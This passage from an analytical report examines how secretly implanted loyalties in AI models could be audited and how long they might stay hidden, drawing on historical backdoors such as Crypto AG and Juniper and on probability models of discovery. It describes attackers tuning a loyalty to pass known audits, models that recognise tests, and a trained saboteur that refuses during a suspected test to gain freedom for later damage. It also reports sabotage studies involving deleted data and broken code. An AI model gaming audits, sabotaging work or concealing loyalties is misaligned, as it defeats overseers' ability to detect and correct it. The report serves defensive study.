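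### Checking one company's model with another's

An attacker who has compromised one company has probably not compromised all its competitors. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI systems from several developers and have the systems check each other's work. If a coding agent with an implanted loyalty put a flaw into a government database, a model from a different company would probably lack the loyalty that could lead it to overlook the flaw.

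A major advantage of this method is that nobody needs to know who the principal is. It works less well when the loyal behaviour looks like an ordinary mistake or a reasonable opinion. Models from different companies often give different answers about policy, so one that was slightly less critical of Russia might not attract attention. If one company were far ahead of the rest, its competitors' models might also not be able to follow the work they were checking. Models from different companies are also not fully independent. In *Phantom Transfer*, text from a Google model passed that model's preferences on to an OpenAI model.

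In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran alignment tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards switched off. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exchange, which covered flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other subjects. Loyalty to a particular person or state was not one of the main subjects, though a future exchange could include it.

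### An attacker who knows the audit and a model that recognises it

An attacker who knows which tests the developer uses can run them in advance and keep adjusting the loyalty until the model passes. Sheshadri and colleagues did something similar when they gathered prompts that had made their models confess and trained the models to give harmless answers instead.

The effect depended on how the model had learned its behaviour. On models trained from documents, the stronger form of this training lowered the agent's success rate with the best conversational tool only from 87% to 83%. On models trained from examples, most of the tool's advantage disappeared. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in an average of 22% of investigations of these hardest models, compared with 51% for the easiest.

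Developers can make this kind of preparation harder by keeping some tests secret, changing them between releases and limiting how many employees know all of them. These measures would not stop a chief executive who could ask for the tests.

A model that can detect tests could defeat an audit that the attacker had never seen. Lamerton and Roger's instructions to Petri listed evidence that the situation was real, and not a researcher's experiment, among the conditions for the loyalty. A frontier model could tell real situations from experiments much better than a small Qwen model could. The developer can make tests more realistic or review real conversations, but a loyalty that appeared in only one conversation in a million would also be hard to find by review.

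### What an audit at release can catch

The most direct test of a release audit is *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic. Researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. They added two harmless versions and ran a lighter form of the company's usual audit on all five.

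Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly and was more than 97% sure about the saboteurs.

A company that relied only on the automated auditor's summary would have caught one of the three and approved the other two. The auditor had found clear sabotage by those two, but lost this evidence when it averaged thousands of scores and summarised the results. Bowman recovered it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

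The saboteurs had not learned to hide from auditors, and they misbehaved in much of their coding work, so the test provides little evidence about whether an audit would find a loyalty that a model carefully concealed. One transcript shows how a more capable model might escape detection. When an employee demanded an unauthorised release, the saboteur considered whether this was a test and reasoned that refusing might earn it more freedom to do damage later. It then refused, which was the correct action, so the auditors could recognise the danger only because they could read its reasoning.

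Real audits at Anthropic also depend partly on AI. The company used the automated investigators described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* to help audit Claude 4, and Treutlein and colleagues confirm that existing Claude models help assess new ones. If an existing model had a loyalty, it could protect a successor that shared it. Having a person read the original transcripts gives some protection, provided that the compromised model did not choose which ones the person sees.

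In the experiments, access to training data worked best. By April 2026, Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos Preview also covered monitoring of the model's training data. But Anthropic's own staff do most of this work, so outsiders must largely trust the company to report what it finds. Other releases get less scrutiny. OpenAI, for example, released o3-pro without a new safety report.

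Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditing at every stage of development, not only before release. An auditor who finds a loyalty after post-training but not in the base model knows roughly when someone inserted it, and whether other releases from that base are likely to have it. They also recommend planting known poisoned examples in the data to check that the filters still catch them, since an attacker may have tampered with the filters too.

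### Auditing a model after its retirement

A developer that keeps a retired model's weights can audit it again years later. Suppose that in 2029 the police discover that an engineer who worked on a 2026 model was taking money from a foreign government. Auditors would then know the likely principal and roughly when the tampering happened. They could question the old model about that government, as at level 4 of the Qwen experiment, and use tools developed since its release.

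This would also make it harder for an attacker to prepare a model for every audit it will face, because an attacker who trains a model to pass the audits of 2026 can't retrain the stored copy to pass those of 2029.

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its released models, which would allow audits after the models are retired, and anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model. A developer that has made no such promise could delete a retired model to save storage, or because an executive did not want it examined.

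A model's weights can show auditors that it is loyal, but not who made it so. To help auditors find that out, the developer would also need to keep its training data, records of who changed that data, and intermediate copies of the model. Comparing two copies could narrow down when the loyalty appeared. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally store a copy at every training step, but acknowledge that this would take an enormous amount of space. A model with a trillion parameters occupies about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 100,000 copies would take 200,000 terabytes. Keeping 100 copies would take only 200 terabytes and could still narrow the search to 1% of the training run.

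Auditors must also be sure that nobody has replaced the stored model with a clean one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed records of each copy and a hash, which is a short code calculated from the weights that changes if anyone alters them. If the developer gave the hash to an outside body on the day of release, any later substitution by an insider would be detectable.

Auditing a model after it has been replaced can't undo what the model did while in use, but it can help the developer decide which current models to examine first: those that share the old model's base, learned from its text or relied on its research. Each stored predecessor therefore gives auditors another chance to find a loyalty that an attacker hopes to pass through many generations.

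## What the cases share, where they differ, and what the numbers imply

The instruction that kept Elon Musk's name out of some of Grok's answers lasted less than a week. Crypto AG's hidden owners kept their access for nearly half a century. Dual_EC's suspected backdoor and the intruders' change to Juniper's firewalls fall in between.

The table's starting points are the secret purchase of Crypto AG in June 1970, NIST's adoption of Dual_EC in June 2006, the first altered Juniper update in August 2012, and the release of Grok 3 in February 2025.

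| | Crypto AG | Dual_EC | Juniper | Grok, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised part | The manufacturer, and through it the ciphers | A published standard (suspected) | One number, Q, in the software | The system prompt |
| What persisted | The owners' control of each new design | The official points and the product defaults | The altered code | One instruction |
| Pace of replacement | Two changes of technology by 1977, with cipher repairs in between | One revision, in 2007, which kept the points | Regular updates, all built on the altered code | Staff can edit a prompt in minutes |
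| Who had to know | A few people at the company, plus intelligence staff | Whoever held the secret number, if anyone did | The intruders | One employee, by xAI's account |
| Who found it | Customers, engineers, other governments, journalists | Outside cryptographers | The company's own review | Users |
| Time to suspicion | 4 years | 1 year 2 months | Over 3 years | At most 6 days |
| Time to proof | Nearly 50 years | 7 years 3 months (strong evidence only) | Over 3 years | At most 6 days |
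| Time to removal | About 48 years | 7 years 10 months (dropped from the draft standard) | Over 3 years | At most 6 days |

Discovery led directly to removal only at Juniper and xAI, where the company responsible for the product wanted the change removed. In the other cases, NIST trusted Dual_EC's designer, and Crypto AG's customers complained to a company that the attackers owned.

Crypto AG's owners also gave up the company before anyone published proof, so exposure didn't end the operation. Specialists had discussed the rigged machines for years. When Schneier (2008) wrote about them in *NSA Backdoors in Crypto AG Ciphering Machines*, a reader complained that his newsletter had already covered the subject in 2004. The CIA kept the company for another ten years. After the February 2020 leak, Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, linked to a 1995 story and remarked that this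 was not new. One of his readers pointed out that people had known about the backdoors but not about who owned the company.

### Control of the design process

Crypto AG's individual weak ciphers typically lasted two to nine years before somebody noticed a flaw, about as long as Dual_EC and the Juniper change. The owners' access lasted much longer because they could choose what replaced each cipher.

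The years before 1970 offer a rough test of this explanation, because the Americans then had influence over Boris Hagelin but did not own his company. According to Crypto Museum, Hagelin suggested in 1953 that the NSA could design the cipher logic of his new CX-52. But the informal understanding failed once it cost him enough money. Unsold machines piled up, and in 1957 he secretly began selling them to countries on the American list of forbidden customers. He sold 347 that year. After the purchase, the owners could tell the company's managers to replace an engineer's strong algorithm with a weaker one.

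As customers, Swiss officials had some control over the design, which seems to have protected them. In *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG*, the parliamentary committee assumes that the company never sold weak devices to the Swiss authorities, and considers it important that they could inspect the machines and even influence their design.

A compromise can still last several years without any such control. Juniper's intruders changed one number and left, and the company's own engineers carried the change from release to release. Crypto AG also succeeded partly because customers kept using old mechanical machines for decades.

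Inertia probably explains survival for a few years, and control of the design explains survival for decades. That conclusion rests on a single long case, Crypto AG, which also benefited from its customers having few good alternatives. Its owners' control became much less valuable once those customers moved to ordinary encryption software.

An attacker who poisons one AI dataset is in a similar position to Juniper's intruders, and keeps the advantage only while the developer still uses that data. A chief executive, or an automated researcher like Banerjee's Agent-C, would be closer to Crypto AG's owners, because either could respond when a loyalty failed to reach the next model.

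### A constant chance of discovery

Suppose that in each model generation there is the same chance, p, that somebody discovers the loyalty, provided nobody has discovered it before. The chance that it stays hidden for n generations is then:

(1 − p)^n

All the inputs here are illustrative. Nobody has measured p for a frontier model, and success rates in the audit experiments ranged from zero to more than 80%, depending on the model and what the auditors had access to. The next table assumes two new generations a year.

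| Chance of discovery per generation | Still hidden after 2 years | After 5 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 97% | 93% | About 50% |
| 1% | 96% | 90% | 37% |
| 5% | 81% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 66% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 20% | 41% | 11% | Practically zero |

A loyalty with a 10% chance of discovery per generation would probably outlast a two-year plan but would almost certainly not stay hidden as long as Crypto AG's secret did. For an even chance of lasting fifty years, the chance of discovery per generation would have to be about 0.7%. In each of a hundred generations, there would have to be a more than 99% chance that auditors, users and employees all missed the loyalty.

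The pace of replacement matters nearly as much as p. OpenAI seems to train new base models less often than twice a year. With one generation a year and the same 10% chance, the loyalty would have a 59% chance of staying hidden for five years, compared with 35% at two generations a year. But people have more time to notice something in a model that stays in use longer, so p might rise as replacement slows.

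Comparing the cases in years also makes Crypto AG look more durable than it was. By 1981, it had sold about ten weak cipher designs, if each redesign counts separately. At the pace assumed here, an AI developer would produce ten model generations in five years.

People found weaknesses in five of the six well-documented product lines, but the operation survived because discovery usually led to a repair by the people running it. If each of ten designs had instead carried a 50% chance of ending the operation, it would have had about one chance in a thousand of surviving all ten.

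For a case like this, p should be the chance that someone discovers the compromise and ends it. If the chance of discovery were 10% per generation but only one discovery in fourteen ended the attacker's access, the compromise would again have about an even chance of lasting a hundred generations.

### Adding the chance that a loyalty fails to pass on

The formula so far assumes that every new model has the loyalty. If it reaches the next generation only with probability c, the chance that it is both present and undiscovered after n replacements is:

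(c(1 − p))^n

With c at 80% and p at 10%, the loyalty has a 72% chance of surviving each replacement undetected. That chance falls to 27% over four replacements and about 4% over ten. The distillation experiments don't give a value for c, because they measured how often a student model showed its teacher's behaviour. A student that shows the behaviour 69% of the time has still inherited it, in a weaker form.

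Over the four replacements, there is a 52% chance that the loyalty fails to pass on before anyone discovers it, and a 21% chance that someone discovers it first. If it disappears undiscovered, the developer never learns that it had an attacker, who may still have access and can try again.

Suppose the attacker does try again whenever the loyalty fails to pass on, and that each attempt has a 20% chance of being caught and otherwise works. The chance that the loyalty is present and hidden after four generations rises from 27% to 56%, but the chance that someone has discovered it or caught the attacker rises from 21% to 44%. An attacker who mostly fears prosecution might prefer to let the loyalty die out.

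### When every audit has the same blind spot

These calculations treat each generation's inspection as a fresh chance, which it isn't when the developer repeats tests that share a blind spot.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer's audits cannot detect a particular loyalty, and a 50% chance that they can, with a 20% probability of finding it in each generation. The average chance of discovery in the first generation is still 10%, but the results for later generations are very different from those of a constant 10% chance.

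| Generations | Hidden, if every loyalty has a 10% chance of discovery | Hidden, if audits can never see half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 66% | 70% |
| 10 | 35% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 50% |

The audits find the detectable loyalties early, so after ten generations about 90% of the surviving loyalties are ones the audits can't detect. By then, the chance of discovery in the next generation has fallen from 10% to 2%. A developer that gave its tenth clean audit as much weight as its first would be badly overconfident.

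Improving the existing tests does little about this. If the developer raises its chance of finding each visible loyalty from 20% to 40% per generation, starting with the fifth, the share still hidden after ten generations falls only from 55% to 51%. If it instead adds a different kind of test that can detect half of the previously invisible loyalties, each with a 20% chance per generation, the share falls to 37%.

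The experiments with loyal Qwen models suggest that one test can find evidence of a loyalty that another misses. Auditors who questioned the models without knowing the principal found nothing, while a search of 100 training conversations found poisoned examples. Dual_EC had a similar blind spot for six years, because mathematics could not show whether anyone had kept the secret number.

Some of the correlation comes from people, because the same small team may write the tests, choose the transcripts and interpret the results for every model, and so could repeat one mistake for years. An outside team or a model from another company might make different mistakes, but it would need enough access to find anything useful.

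### How many people can keep the secret

An attacker also has to worry about accomplices. The physicist David Robert Grimes proposed a simple way to estimate this risk. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumes that everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance, q, of leaking it in a given year, and that one leak is enough to expose it. If the number of people who know, N, stays constant, the chance of exposure within t years is:

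L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − q)^N))

The bracketed term after t is the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a year. For small groups, this chance is close to N times q, so doubling the number of people roughly doubles it.

Grimes estimated q from three exposed secrets: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study (in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated) and misleading forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. PRISM involved 30,000 people and stayed secret for six years, which gave about 4 leaks per million people per year. Tuskegee gave nearly the same rate. The FBI case involved 500 people and also stayed secret for six years, which gave 245 leaks per million people per year, about 60 times the PRISM rate.

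His main results use the lowest rate, which favours the conspirators. The next table shows how many people can know a secret before the chance of exposure exceeds 5%, and adds the same calculation with the highest rate.

| Time | Most people at the lowest leak rate | Most people at the highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | About 2,520 | About 42 |
| 10 years | About 1,260 | About 21 |
| 50 years | About 250 | About 4 |

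If 50 people had known about Crypto AG at any one time (a made-up figure), the model would put the chance of a leak exposing it over 48 years at 1% with the lowest rate and 44% with the highest. That range is too wide to be much help in predicting a particular case.

The estimates of q are also weak. The independent scholar Kurtis Hagen objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail* (2022) that Grimes counted each organisation's entire staff, although most employees probably knew nothing. If only 300 people had really known about PRISM, the leak rate per person would be a hundred times higher, and only two or three people could safely share a secret for fifty years.

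Most of Hagen's other objections, by contrast, suggest that secrets last longer than Grimes estimated. Grimes counted the Tuskegee study as a 25-year secret, starting when doctors had penicillin and withheld it, but the deception had begun 15 years earlier. Using all 40 years would cut the leak rate by more than a third and raise the fifty-year limit from about 250 people to 390. Hagen also argues that Tuskegee proves large secrets can last, since by Grimes's count 6,700 people kept it for four decades. It does, but a single case doesn't show that large secrets are likely to last.

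nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out a separate mathematical mistake. The formula for a shrinking group allowed the chance that a secret had already come out to fall over time, which is impossible. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this, and the results for groups of constant size did not change. In the same discussion, Martin Robbins objected that nobody could derive a general leak rate from three values so far apart. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none. Grimes (2021) reused his lowest rate from 2016 in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

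In several of these cases, one leak was not enough. Hagen notes that in 2006 a technician at the telephone company AT&T described its cooperation with the NSA, and little changed. Edward Snowden, who came forward seven years later, had documents. A group that included a health service employee wrote to two leading newspapers about Tuskegee, apparently without effect. Former employees of Crypto AG also had little effect when they spoke out in the 1990s.

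The model's most useful result for a secret loyalty is that a handful of accomplices adds little risk. Five people who keep the secret for five years have a 0.01% chance of exposure at the lowest rate and 0.6% at the highest. The attacker should worry more about people who don't know the secret but might notice its effects, and Grimes deliberately left them out of the calculation.

In the four cases in the first table, the first warnings came from customers, outside cryptographers, Juniper's reviewers and Grok's users. None clearly came from someone who was in on the secret. An automated researcher that cuts the number of human accomplices from five to one therefore removes only a small part of the attacker's risk of exposure. It would help the attacker far more by also replacing the engineers and data reviewers who might have asked questions.

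### Catching a principal once

Banerjee points out that defenders need to catch each attacker only once. A company that shuts out the attacker behind a secret loyalty can then train its next model with more confidence. This does not apply to accidental misalignment, since the same training methods might produce the same problem again.

This works only if the defenders can identify the attacker and are able and willing to act. Crypto AG's customers repeatedly detected the weak ciphers but usually could not tell who was responsible. Nobody has publicly identified Juniper's intruders, so the company could remove their code but could not make sure they stayed away.

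Swiss intelligence knew from 1993 who was behind Crypto AG, and it chose to share in the benefits. In 2007, the parliamentary committee that oversees it saw a fact sheet explaining that American and allied intelligence agencies were behind weaknesses that many manufacturers built in for some customers. According to the committee's report, nobody told its members about Crypto AG itself.

The Swiss government acted only after the CIA had given up Crypto AG, and its measures affected companies in Switzerland. It suspended the general export licences of Crypto AG's successors in December 2019, and two months later officials filed a criminal complaint about possible breaches of export rules. The committee found the legal basis for both steps inadequate.

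A foreign intelligence service that loses one recruit at an AI company can look for another, so catching the person who changed the training data may not stop the service. xAI had a related problem without a state's involvement. It traced the February instruction to an employee, but in May someone again changed Grok's prompt without permission.

Suppose half of all discoveries lead to the right principal, and the company shuts out half of the principals it identifies. A quarter of discoveries would then end a principal's attempts. With a 10% chance of discovery per generation, the principal would have a 78% chance of still being able to try after ten generations. But an honest developer would still remove each loyalty it found, so the principal would have to start again each time.

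The claim is strongest for an ordinary employee acting alone, who could lose their career and be prosecuted after one mistake. That risk might deter many people from trying, which is what Banerjee mainly hopes for. The claim is weakest when the principal runs the company and can decide what happens to the evidence. Heinz Wagner, Crypto AG's chief executive, for example, spent years calming customers who had found real flaws.

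### The secrets missing from the sample

As with the Grok episodes, this comparison includes only secrets that people discovered, so the average discovery time will be too short if some attackers kept their secrets hidden for good.

The two audit models show how misleading this can be. Suppose many loyalties are implanted at the same time, and a historian looks only at those discovered in the first ten generations, at two generations a year. If each loyalty has a 10% chance of discovery per generation, the discovered ones will have lasted an average of 2.3 years. If audits can never detect half of them and have a 20% chance per generation of finding each of the others, the average will be 1.9 years. Discovery would look faster to the historian in the second case, even though half the loyalties stay hidden forever.

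Grimes acknowledged that estimating the leak rate from exposed conspiracies might make it too high. He thought his other cautious assumptions made up for this, and noted that even small conspiracies such as Watergate had come out quickly. But Watergate is another exposed case, so it can't be used to estimate how many similar plots succeeded.

The sample is also biased towards remarkable cases. The CIA wrote a 96-page history of Crypto AG because the operation had gone so well, and historians know the details because someone leaked that history. A similar operation that failed after six months would probably not have produced such a document. Even the Crypto AG record has gaps, because between 2011 and 2014 Swiss intelligence destroyed correspondence with foreign partner services.

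No secret loyalty has been publicly confirmed in a deployed frontier model, so there are no AI discovery times from which to estimate p.
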